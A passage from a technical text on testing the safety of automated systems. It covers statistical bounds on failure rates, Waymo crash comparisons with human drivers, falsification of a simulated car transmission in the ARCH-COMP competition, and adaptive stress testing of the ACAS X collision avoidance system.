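Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 10^{-12})$, or about 1.8 trillion runs. At a thousand simulations a second, the runs required by the binomial calculation take 50 minutes, while those required by Hoeffding's inequality take 58 years. The main reason for the gap is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including the result of a fair coin toss scored as 0 or 1. Results from a system that almost never fails vary far less than that, and the binomial calculation uses this fact.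 Hoeffding's inequality also covers errors in both directions, but a one-sided version still requires 1.5 trillion runs.

### Adding prior beliefs

People usually want to know the probability that the failure rate $p$ is below some limit $p_0$. A Bayesian calculation can provide this, but the tester must first choose a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about $p$ before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ becomes $\text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$, so $a$ and $b$ act like counts of failures and successes from earlier runs.

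If every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand ($a = b = 1$), then after $n$ clean runs

$$P(p \le p_0 \mid n \text{ clean runs}) = 1 - (1-p_0)^{n+1}.$$

This reaches 95 per cent one run earlier than the classical calculation, so the distance required for road deaths is still 275 million miles. Another common choice for someone who claims to know little, $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, reduces it to about 176 million. A developer who chose $a = 1$ and $b = 275$ million would reach 95 per cent before the car had driven any miles.

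Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this arbitrariness. The tester states only a limited belief that the evidence can support, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose that engineers, after design reviews and simulations, believe with probability $\theta$ that the death rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a tenth of the human rate $p_0$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p_0$, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. After $n$ clean miles, the engineers can claim at least

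$$P(p \le p_0 \mid n \text{ clean miles}) = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

This reaches 95 per cent after 300 million miles with $\theta = 0.5$, 76 million with $\theta = 0.9$ and 524 million with $\theta = 0.1$. The required mileage still depends heavily on judgement, but a regulator can see the judgement and ask for the evidence behind it. The engineers also have to give a probability for a stricter bound on the rate than the one they want to prove. If they can only give a probability that the rate is at most $p_0$ itself, then $\varepsilon = p_0$ and the result stays at $\theta$ however far the cars drive.

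### Waymo's record

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have published peer-reviewed comparisons of the company's driverless cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises their results. The 2024 study covered 7.1 million miles and found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. The 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

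The most detailed independent comparison is an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety preprint that has not yet passed peer review. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. It left out motorways because Waymo did not yet use them.

Most of the work was in deciding what to count. American regulators required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on 977 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation in use, and of the remaining 736 they judged 159 to be definitely or possibly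 reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving without a human driver:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
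| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The intervals are about as wide as the formula for relative error predicts. With 64 crashes, the relative error is 12.5 per cent, which is small enough to establish a large reduction overall. With only three crashes involving cyclists, it is 58 per cent, so nobody can tell from these data whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers around cyclists. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that comparison is based on two crashes.

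Other companies' cars may do worse than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other operators publish little or no mileage. An earlier comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that companies reported to California regulators. Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, and its competitor Cruise had a significantly higher one.

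### The choice of benchmark

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a driverless car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment safe. The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock noted that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, partly accounts for such improvements by including a comparison with newer cars. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of human-driven cars seems to explain little of its advantage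 in claims.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for comparisons of injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang, whose data include other operators, found an injury in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless crashes with a passenger in the car, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference between the two rates. That part of the difference is not evidence of better driving, though having fewer people at risk may still benefit the public.

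### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo in the 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 involvements on average and a one-in-three chance of having none. With 95 per cent confidence, the absence of fatal crashes excludes only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate. The large reduction in injury crashes makes a rate that high unlikely, but this infers the risk of fatal crashes from other kinds of crash.

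Against this benchmark, Waymo would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse than human drivers. The figure is half of Kalra and Paddock's because they counted deaths on all American roads, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted every driver involved in a fatal crash and left out motorways. Waymo passed 136 million miles during 2025, but that is enough only if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. One such crash would raise the requirement to 215 million miles, and two to 286 million. A Waymo can also be involved in a fatal crash that it did not cause, such as when a speeding driver hits it while it is stationary. A tester who counts only the deaths that the cars cause would have to sort the human crashes by fault too.

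### Updates, routes and near misses

All these calculations assume that $p$ is constant, but Waymo's software changes. Strictly, every update resets the mileage to zero. This is tolerable for ordinary crashes. Waymo drove about 120 million miles in 2025, or 10 million a month. At the human rate, its cars would have about 41 police-reportable crashes a month, compared with 13 at the rate that Teoh and colleagues measured. If an update made the cars as crash-prone as people, the company should notice within weeks. But Waymo would need nearly 14 months to drive 136 million miles on one version, and a doubled death rate could easily go undetected for most of that time.

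Engineers could extrapolate from the improvement so far with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue to the aviation target. Even so, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A more modest option is to treat the earlier versions' record as part of the evidence for $\theta$ in the conservative Bayesian calculation. This seems reasonable after a small change, but the engineers would have to argue that the change was small.

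A fleet's routes can make it look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose that people and driverless cars are equally safe, with 2 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard ones. If people drive 80 per cent of their miles on hard roads and driverless cars drive 20 per cent of theirs there, the driverless cars will have 41 per cent fewer crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues removed much of this bias by matching cities and leaving out motorways, but some may remain. Roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 8 per cent of human ones. Nobody has published Waymo's mileage by speed limit, and slow city streets might have more crashes per mile because they have more junctions. The direction of any remaining bias is therefore unclear.

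Near misses and minor collisions are much more common than deaths, so their rates can be estimated from fewer miles. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board to be enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rates of its two mildest classes of event. But minor events can be used to estimate deaths reliably only if the ratio between them is known, and a ratio measured on human drivers may not apply to a machine that crashes differently.

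Waymo's cars seem to crash differently from human drivers. They hit other vehicles from behind at 9 per cent of the human rate, and are hit from behind at 60 per cent of the human rate. Jang compared the mix of crashes across all operators with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share for the driverless cars. He used a language model to classify the crash reports by type, and it agreed with the structured data only 74 per cent of the time. However, he estimated that the model would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes for error alone to explain the difference.

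Counting near misses has a further weakness if it relies on the car's own sensors. A car that fails to detect a cyclist and passes a few inches from her by luck may record nothing unusual.

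## A car's automatic transmission: searching for any failure

A tester with a simulator can choose the inputs and look for failures directly, whereas a company that counts crashes on public roads has to wait for them to happen. The simplest form of this search for failures is falsification, which means finding any failure and needs no disturbance model. Researchers have compared falsification tools every year since 2017 in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that tests or verifies cyber-physical systems.

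One of the competition's standard problems is a simulated automatic transmission, derived from a model by the software company MathWorks. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, and may press both at once. The simulation lasts 33 seconds and returns the car's speed $v$, the engine speed $\omega$ in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear, from 1 to 4. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists ten requirements for this model, which are test problems rather than real safety rules. The organisers chose the numbers to make violations somewhat difficult to find, according to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021).

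### Requirements as formulas

The organisers write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. The symbol $\square_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now", and $\lozenge_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment" in that interval. The first requirement is that the speed stays below 120 km/h for 20 seconds:

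$$\square_{[0,20]}\,(v < 120).$$

Another is that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 km/h for the first four:

$$\big(\square_{[0,30]}\,(\omega < 3000)\big) \rightarrow \big(\square_{[0,4]}\,(v < 35)\big).$$

To violate the requirement, a driver has to reach 35 km/h within four seconds and keep the engine below 3,000 rpm for all 30 seconds.

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, which gives a search no direction. A car that peaks at 119 km/h and one that peaks at 20 both satisfy the first requirement. Robustness, which is negative for a violation, supplies the missing information. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas proposed such a measure for temporal logic in 2006, and Alexandre Donzé and Maler later defined it for signal temporal logic. The definition starts from basic conditions of the form $g > 0$ and builds up to larger formulas:

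$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(g > 0,\, t) &= g(t) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
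\end{aligned}$$

"And" takes the minimum because the whole requirement fails if any part fails, while "or" takes the maximum because satisfying one part is enough.

The condition $v < 120$ is the same as $120 - v > 0$, so the robustness of the first requirement is

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \big(120 - v(t)\big).$$

A run that peaks at 112 km/h has a robustness of 8. For the second requirement, "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" means "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 2,900 rpm and the car at 33 km/h, the robustness is $\max(-100, 2) = 2$. If the driver presses harder, so that the engine peaks at 3,050 rpm and the car at 37 km/h, it is $\max(50, -2) = 50$. The second run meets the requirement even though the car exceeds 35 km/h, because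 the speed limit applies only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm.

### One search, step by step

A throttle signal can have any shape, so the tester first describes it with a few numbers. In the competition's fixed format, the pedals can jump at most once every five seconds. Over 20 seconds, this leaves four throttle settings and four brake settings. The search then simulates one choice of settings, computes the robustness, and proposes new settings, repeating until the robustness falls below zero.

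An invented car makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each percentage point of throttle, held for five seconds, adds 0.31 km/h, and the driver never brakes. The speed never falls, so the smallest margin is always the one at 20 seconds. Hill climbing, the simplest search, changes one setting at a time and keeps the change if the robustness falls:

| Simulation | Throttle settings | Final speed (km/h) | Robustness | Decision |
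|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 80, 40, 90 | 83.7 | 36.3 | Start |
| 2 | 60, 80, 100, 90 | 102.3 | 17.7 | Keep |
| 3 | 30, 80, 100, 90 | 93.0 | 27.0 | Reject |
| 4 | 95, 80, 100, 90 | 113.2 | 6.8 | Keep |
| 5 | 95, 100, 100, 90 | 119.4 | 0.6 | Keep |
| 6 | 95, 100, 100, 98 | 121.8 | −1.8 | Stop: failure found |

Finding a failure in only six simulations was lucky, but choosing settings at random would typically take far more. The car exceeds 120 km/h only if the four throttle settings fall short of full throttle by a total of less than 13 points, which happens about once in 87,000 random attempts.

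### What better search methods add

Hill climbing gets stuck at any input that is better than its neighbours, even if a failure lies elsewhere. This can easily happen with a real transmission, where a small change in throttle may change when the car shifts gear. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input, with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in robustness and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The search therefore explores more widely at first, then accepts worse inputs less often as $T$ falls. The change that hill climbing rejected in the third simulation has $\Delta = 9.3$, so simulated annealing would accept it 39 per cent of the time at $T = 10$ and about once in 11,000 times at $T = 1$.

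CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a normal distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best inputs in the batch and adjusts the spread in each direction. For the invented car, the distribution would gradually stretch in the direction in which all four settings rise together.

Bayesian optimisation is meant for slow simulations. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the robustness of each untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction. The method then tests an input where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is large. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) adapts the method to look for any input with robustness below zero instead of the lowest possible robustness, since a tester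 only needs a failure. The thesis also proposes a line search that favours extreme values, because these often violate requirements. On the invented car, holding full throttle throughout the test violates the requirement at the first attempt.

All these methods simulate every run from the start, but rapidly exploring random trees, a path planning method, reuse partial runs. Each node of the tree is a state the car has reached. The algorithm picks a random target state, finds the node nearest to it, and simulates a few seconds from that node with several pedal settings. It then adds to the tree whichever resulting state is closest to the target. Because the targets are spread over the whole state space, the tree keeps growing into new regions. If the tree already contains a state in which the invented car is doing 90 km/h after 15 seconds, simulating five more seconds at full throttle is enough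 to reach 121 km/h. To measure which node is nearest, the tester has to decide how many rpm count as the same distance as one km/h.

*Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, 2020) combines a tree search with hill climbing. The tree search divides the input signal into time segments and splits its effort between promising regions of input and neglected ones. Hill climbing chooses the exact values.

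### The scale problem

Mixing units causes trouble in robustness too. Suppose the car must stay below 120 km/h and the engine below 4,750 rpm, and that a run peaks at 110 km/h and 4,450 rpm. The margins are 10 and 300, and the robustness is the smaller margin, 10. If a new input raises the engine speed to 4,700 rpm and leaves the car's speed unchanged, the robustness is still 10, so it gives the search no sign of progress. The engine speed affects the robustness only once it is within 10 rpm of its limit. Yet in the first run the engine speed was already proportionally closer to its limit than the car's speed was, at 6.3 per cent below compared with 8.3 per cent.

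One remedy is to normalise the margins, for instance by dividing each by its limit. The margins become 0.083 for the car's speed and 0.063 for the engine's, so the minimum is now the engine's margin. But the tester has to choose the divisors, and the proportionally closer limit may not be easier to break. In the 2026 competition, random pedal signals broke the 4,750 rpm limit after 19 simulations on average, but never broke the 120 km/h limit in 15,000. If the car's speed were proportionally closer to its limit, a normalised search would aim for the much harder violation.

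To avoid comparing the margins, Zhang's remedy treats each part of the formula as a slot machine in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing. In each round, the algorithm picks one part and runs hill climbing on that margin alone. It most often picks the part that has produced the best rewards so far, but it keeps trying the other. Suppose that one round cuts the engine's margin from 300 to 150 and another cuts the speed's margin from 10 to 9. If the reward is the proportional reduction, it is 50 per cent for the engine and 10 per cent for the speed, whatever the units. Requirements joined by "or" need a separate version of the algorithm, because both parts must fail at the same moment.

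### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Seven tools took part in 2025 (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*) and eight in 2026. The teams ran their tools on their own computers, with ten trials per requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives results in the fixed format for the 120 km/h limit and for a variant of the engine requirement: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 50 km/h for the first eight seconds. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its results are from 2025.

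| Tool | How it searches | 120 km/h limit | Engine requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Without guidance | 0 | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO | Optimises a cheap approximation of the model, then checks the result on the model | 0 | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on robustness and a hand-written score | 0 | 9 (294) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (53) |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree that predicts robustness | No result | 10 (265) |
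| ForeSee | Tree search over parts of the formula, with CMA-ES | 8 (473) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro | Language model that proposes inputs | 10 (1) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) |
| FReaK (2025) | Linear approximation of the model | 10 (4.5) | 10 (17) |

Random sampling found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial, so only the 120 km/h limit needed a better method. On the engine requirement, random sampling beat two of the optimisers, although one of them, Ψ-TaLiRo, had to share a budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements. Ten trials are also a small sample, and ForeSee broke the 120 km/h limit in five trials in 2025 and in eight in 2026.

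GLLMPro succeeded with its first test every time. It asks a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, for new inputs based on the requirement, the input ranges and the results so far. The team kept the original signal names, so the model could have used general knowledge that full throttle helps break a speed limit. GLLMPro did no better than ATheNA on the engine requirement, which calls for a careful balance between speed and revs. Knowledge of the system does not always help. ATheNA's hand-written score for the 120 km/h limit also rewards a high throttle and a low brake, yet ATheNA failed in all ten trials. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares another tool based on a language model with the best 2025 entrants.

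FReaK violated every transmission requirement in every trial in 2025, usually within 25 simulations. It uses simulation data to build a linear approximation of the system in a higher-dimensional space, then computes the approximation's reachable states and solves for the trajectory with the lowest robustness among them. It runs the corresponding input on the real model and, if the run does not violate the requirement, adds the result to the data and repeats. Like the proofs about aircraft, FReaK uses reachability analysis, but an error in its approximation wastes only a simulation because it tests each input on the real model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a generative model to steer the search and takes FReaK as its baseline on the same transmission.

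Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. The tools start with different amounts of information, some need tuning for each requirement, and several were not run on every problem.

No tool has found a violation of SB2, a requirement for an artificially generated neural network model, since the organisers added it in 2025. In the fixed format, no tool found a violation of a simulated steam condenser's pressure limits in either year. In the free format, where teams choose the shape of the input signal, FReaK found violations in all ten trials in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. The condenser can therefore violate its limits, but possibly only with input signals that the fixed format excludes.

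### Rechecking the failures

A claimed failure should be easy to check, because anyone can run the input again. When Ernst and colleagues first checked claimed failures independently in 2021, they found several kinds of mistakes. One team had miscopied a formula, and another had made a copy-and-paste error in its data. A shared file gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. The checking program rejected other teams' correct results because its settings for one requirement, carried over from an earlier tool, were wrong.

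The tool FalCAuN had a more systematic problem because it approximates the system by a finite automaton and samples the signals only at intervals, so it can miss what happens in between. The checkers could not confirm any of its 49 reported violations of the engine requirement with the 50 km/h limit. Ernst and colleagues point out that such near misses can still interest an engineer because they reveal a design with too little margin.

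Numerical error also makes it harder to tell whether a reported failure is valid. The 2021 checkers accepted a reported violation of the 120 km/h limit if the repeated run came within 1.2 km/h of it. In 2025, the checking program rejected some inputs for an engine's fuel controller because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules forbid. The teams had used values just below 61.2, but the file format had rounded them up. The program also rejected results for a controller that levitates a magnet. The organisers confirmed these results by hand but had no time to find the cause of the rejection, and the program's developer had left the competition. A recheck can therefore be wrong, but a disagreement shows the organisers which results to investigate.

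### Volvo's models

The transmission model is small and quick to simulate. Lidén Eddeland (2022), in *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied falsification to models from Volvo Cars and found that academic benchmarks often don't reflect the difficulties of industry, where tests can be slow and engineers have to check many complex requirements. If each simulation took an hour, a single trial of 1,500 simulations would take about two months.

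Volvo's engineers also did not write their requirements in temporal logic. Lidén Eddeland developed a method that automatically translates requirements expressed as operations on signals into formulas, so a tool can compute their robustness. He also developed an algorithm for testing many requirements together, which concentrates on the inputs that matter most for the requirement it targets. A tester can check one simulation against every requirement, so a run aimed at one may reveal a violation of another. He concluded that the methods can be useful if the tester has enough information about the system. Needing this information makes it less appealing to treat a system as a black box, though the competition results for GLLMPro and ATheNA suggest that information helps more with some requirements than with others.

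### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failure only because it tested the wrong inputs. None of the 15,000 random simulations broke the 120 km/h limit, so by the same rule as for clean miles, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.02 per cent of the possible inputs break it. This is consistent with the failures that other tools found, which occupy a tiny part of the input space. But drivers do not press pedals at random, and holding the throttle down for 20 seconds is quite plausible on a motorway slip road, so the inputs that cause failures could make up a much larger share of real driving. The 0.02 per cent bound also assumes independent random draws, so it does not apply to tests chosen by an optimiser.

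The input format restricts which failures any search can find. For example, one requirement is that the transmission stays in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials with the fixed format, after about 20 simulations on average, but in only one trial with the free format, perhaps because smoother pedal signals cause fewer abrupt shifts. Ramezani therefore studied how well different types of input signal cover the possible values, times and frequencies.

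Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to provide a guarantee when a search finds no failure. It divides the inputs into regions, predicts the robustness in each with a statistical model, and calculates 95 per cent confidence bounds on the share of inputs that fail. The bounds are reliable only if the model is accurate. For the 120 km/h limit in the fixed format, the upper bound was 0.056 per cent, in line with random sampling. But both bounds were zero for two requirements that can be violated. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of the first, on the spacing of five cars in a line, in eight trials out of ten. Part-X itself had found violations of the second, a transmission requirement about second gear, in all ten trials.

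Coverage measures describe where the tests have been without predicting anything. Dispersion, the radius of the largest empty ball, measures the biggest gap. Star discrepancy measures how evenly $n$ tests fill the space. With every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

$$D^* = \sup_{B} \left| \frac{\text{number of tests in } B}{n} - \text{volume of } B \right|,$$

where $B$ is any box with one corner at the origin. Take a single throttle setting and ten tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Dispersion and discrepancy are both 0.05. If the tester adds ninety more tests at 0.1, the biggest gap stays the same, but the box from 0 to 0.1 now contains 91 per cent of the tests and 10 per cent of the space, so the discrepancy rises to 0.81. The tester has spent most of the budget on one spot.

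Neither measure accounts for how close the tests came to a failure. On the invented car, a tester could try 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent for each of the four throttle settings, making 625 tests. Every possible throttle input would then be within 10 percentage points of a tested input in each setting. But the fastest run, with all four settings at 90 per cent, would reach only 111.6 km/h, so the tester would miss the failure that occurs at full throttle. Covering four brake settings as well would take 390,625 tests.

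Coverage can support a proof if the tester knows how fast the outcome can change with the settings. On the invented car, moving all four settings by 10 points changes the final speed by at most 12.4 km/h. The 625 tests therefore prove that the car never exceeds 124 km/h, which would be enough if the limit were 140. The real transmission has no such simple bound, because a slight change in throttle can trigger a gear change. For systems of this kind, Lidén Eddeland proposes measuring coverage by which modes of the physical system the tests have exercised. By this measure, tests in which the car never reaches fourth gear are incomplete, however evenly their throttle settings are spread.

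## The collision avoidance system ACAS X: searching for the most likely failure

Falsification searches for any failure, however unlikely. Any collision avoidance system can fail if another pilot swerves into the aircraft's path at the last second, so falsification may return a manoeuvre that hardly any pilot would make. Researchers testing ACAS X therefore used a disturbance model to search for the most likely failures.

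### Advisories and encounters

ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, is the planned successor to TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which at least 25,000 aircraft carry, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). Both systems give two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory gives an instruction about vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It may forbid a climb or descent, or require one at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later raise the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. If both aircraft carry such a system, the units exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft in the same direction.

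TCAS follows hard-coded rules, while ACAS X, as the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal explains, uses a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The aim is to choose actions that earn the highest expected total reward.

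In these tests, a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Testers simulate realistic traffic with an encounter model, which is a disturbance model for aircraft that meet. MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted one to a large amount of radar data from American airspace. The model supplies the aircraft's starting positions, headings and speeds, and the turns, climbs and accelerations that the pilots intend to make from second to second.

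### Millions of simulated encounters

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results from large simulation studies at Lincoln Laboratory. The rates are the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Rate with TCAS | Rate with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, the radar-based model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
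| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |

In another set of encounters, ACAS Xa alerted 52 per cent fewer aircraft and reversed its advice 46 per cent less often. The rates are per encounter, not per flight, and depend heavily on which encounters the testers simulate. With TCAS, for example, the rate in the third set is almost 190 times the rate in the first.

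If every encounter in the first set counts equally, the simulations produced about 1,300 near collisions with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. Each rate then has a relative error of about 3 per cent, small enough to establish that ACAS Xa reduces near collisions. But the rates count only whether each encounter ended in a near collision, so they do not show whether the remaining ones come from late advice, slow pilots or sharp turns. An engineer could replay the thousand or so failures to find out, but each version of the software would need millions of new simulations. Direct sampling also does not search for the most likely failure from a given starting position.

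### An agent that chooses the disturbances

Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, turns the search for a likely failure into a second Markov decision process. ACAS X is now part of the simulated world, and the decisions belong to a testing program, or agent, that chooses the disturbances. The state is the state of the whole simulation, and an action is one second's worth of pilot behaviour. The agent uses reinforcement learning, improving its choices by trial and error according to this reward:

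$$
R = \begin{cases}
R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\
-d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\
\log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the step rewards add up to $\log p(\mathbf{x})$, the log-likelihood of the whole run. The miss distance guides the agent toward a failure before it has found one, as robustness does in falsification. Once it has found one, bringing the aircraft even closer together adds no reward, so the agent can improve its score only by finding a more likely failure.

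### When the reward works

Lee and colleagues say that maximising this reward yields the most likely failure if the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is "sufficiently large". The size it needs to be follows from comparing total rewards. A failure scores $\log p(\mathbf{x}) + R_E$ and a safe run scores $\log p(\mathbf{x}) - d$. The most likely failure, $\mathbf{x}^*$, therefore wins only if, for every safe run $\mathbf{x}'$,

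$$
R_E + d(\mathbf{x}') > \log p(\mathbf{x}') - \log p(\mathbf{x}^*).
$$

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that the agent would gain by giving up on failure and letting an ordinary run take place.

The braking car, whose camera has a 10% chance of missing the lorry at each look, shows what happens if the gap is too small. In its most likely run, the camera detects the lorry five times and the car stops 35 metres from it. This run has a likelihood of 0.590 and a log-likelihood of −0.53, compared with 0.00729 and −4.92 for the most likely failure. If the tester measures $d$ in metres, the safe run scores −35.53, and the failure scores higher even with $R_E = 0$. If $d$ is in kilometres, the safe run scores −0.56. The failure then scores −0.92 with $R_E = 4$, so the highest-scoring run contains no crash. With $R_E = 5$, the failure scores 0.08 and is again the highest-scoring run.

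A long encounter may need a much larger gap. If one normally distributed disturbance has to be three standard deviations from its mean at every step, it lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 each time, or 225 over 50 steps. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this problem for ACAS X by giving runs that end safely an infinite penalty. However, every safe run then gets the same score, so the agent gets no guidance on how to get closer to a failure.

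The miss distance that Lee and colleagues used gives hints, but some are misleading. An aircraft that passes 200 feet directly above another has $d = 200$ and would have to be 100 feet lower to count as a failure. One that passes 490 feet to the side and 110 feet above has $d = 502$, although it would have to be only 10 feet lower.

Even with a correct reward, the agent may not find the best run. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum, as hill climbing can. A finite search therefore returns the most likely failure it found, which may not be the most likely failure overall.

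### Searching over random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. The program kept information from one second to the next that the testers could neither read nor set, which rules out any algorithm that needs to restore a chosen state. Lee and colleagues solved this with random seeds. A simulator's random number generator always produces the same values when it starts from the same seed. The agent chooses a seed for each second, and the simulator converts it into pilot behaviour. To return to an earlier situation, the agent restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

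The agent chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are sequences of seeds. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the agent follows seeds already in the tree or tries a new one.
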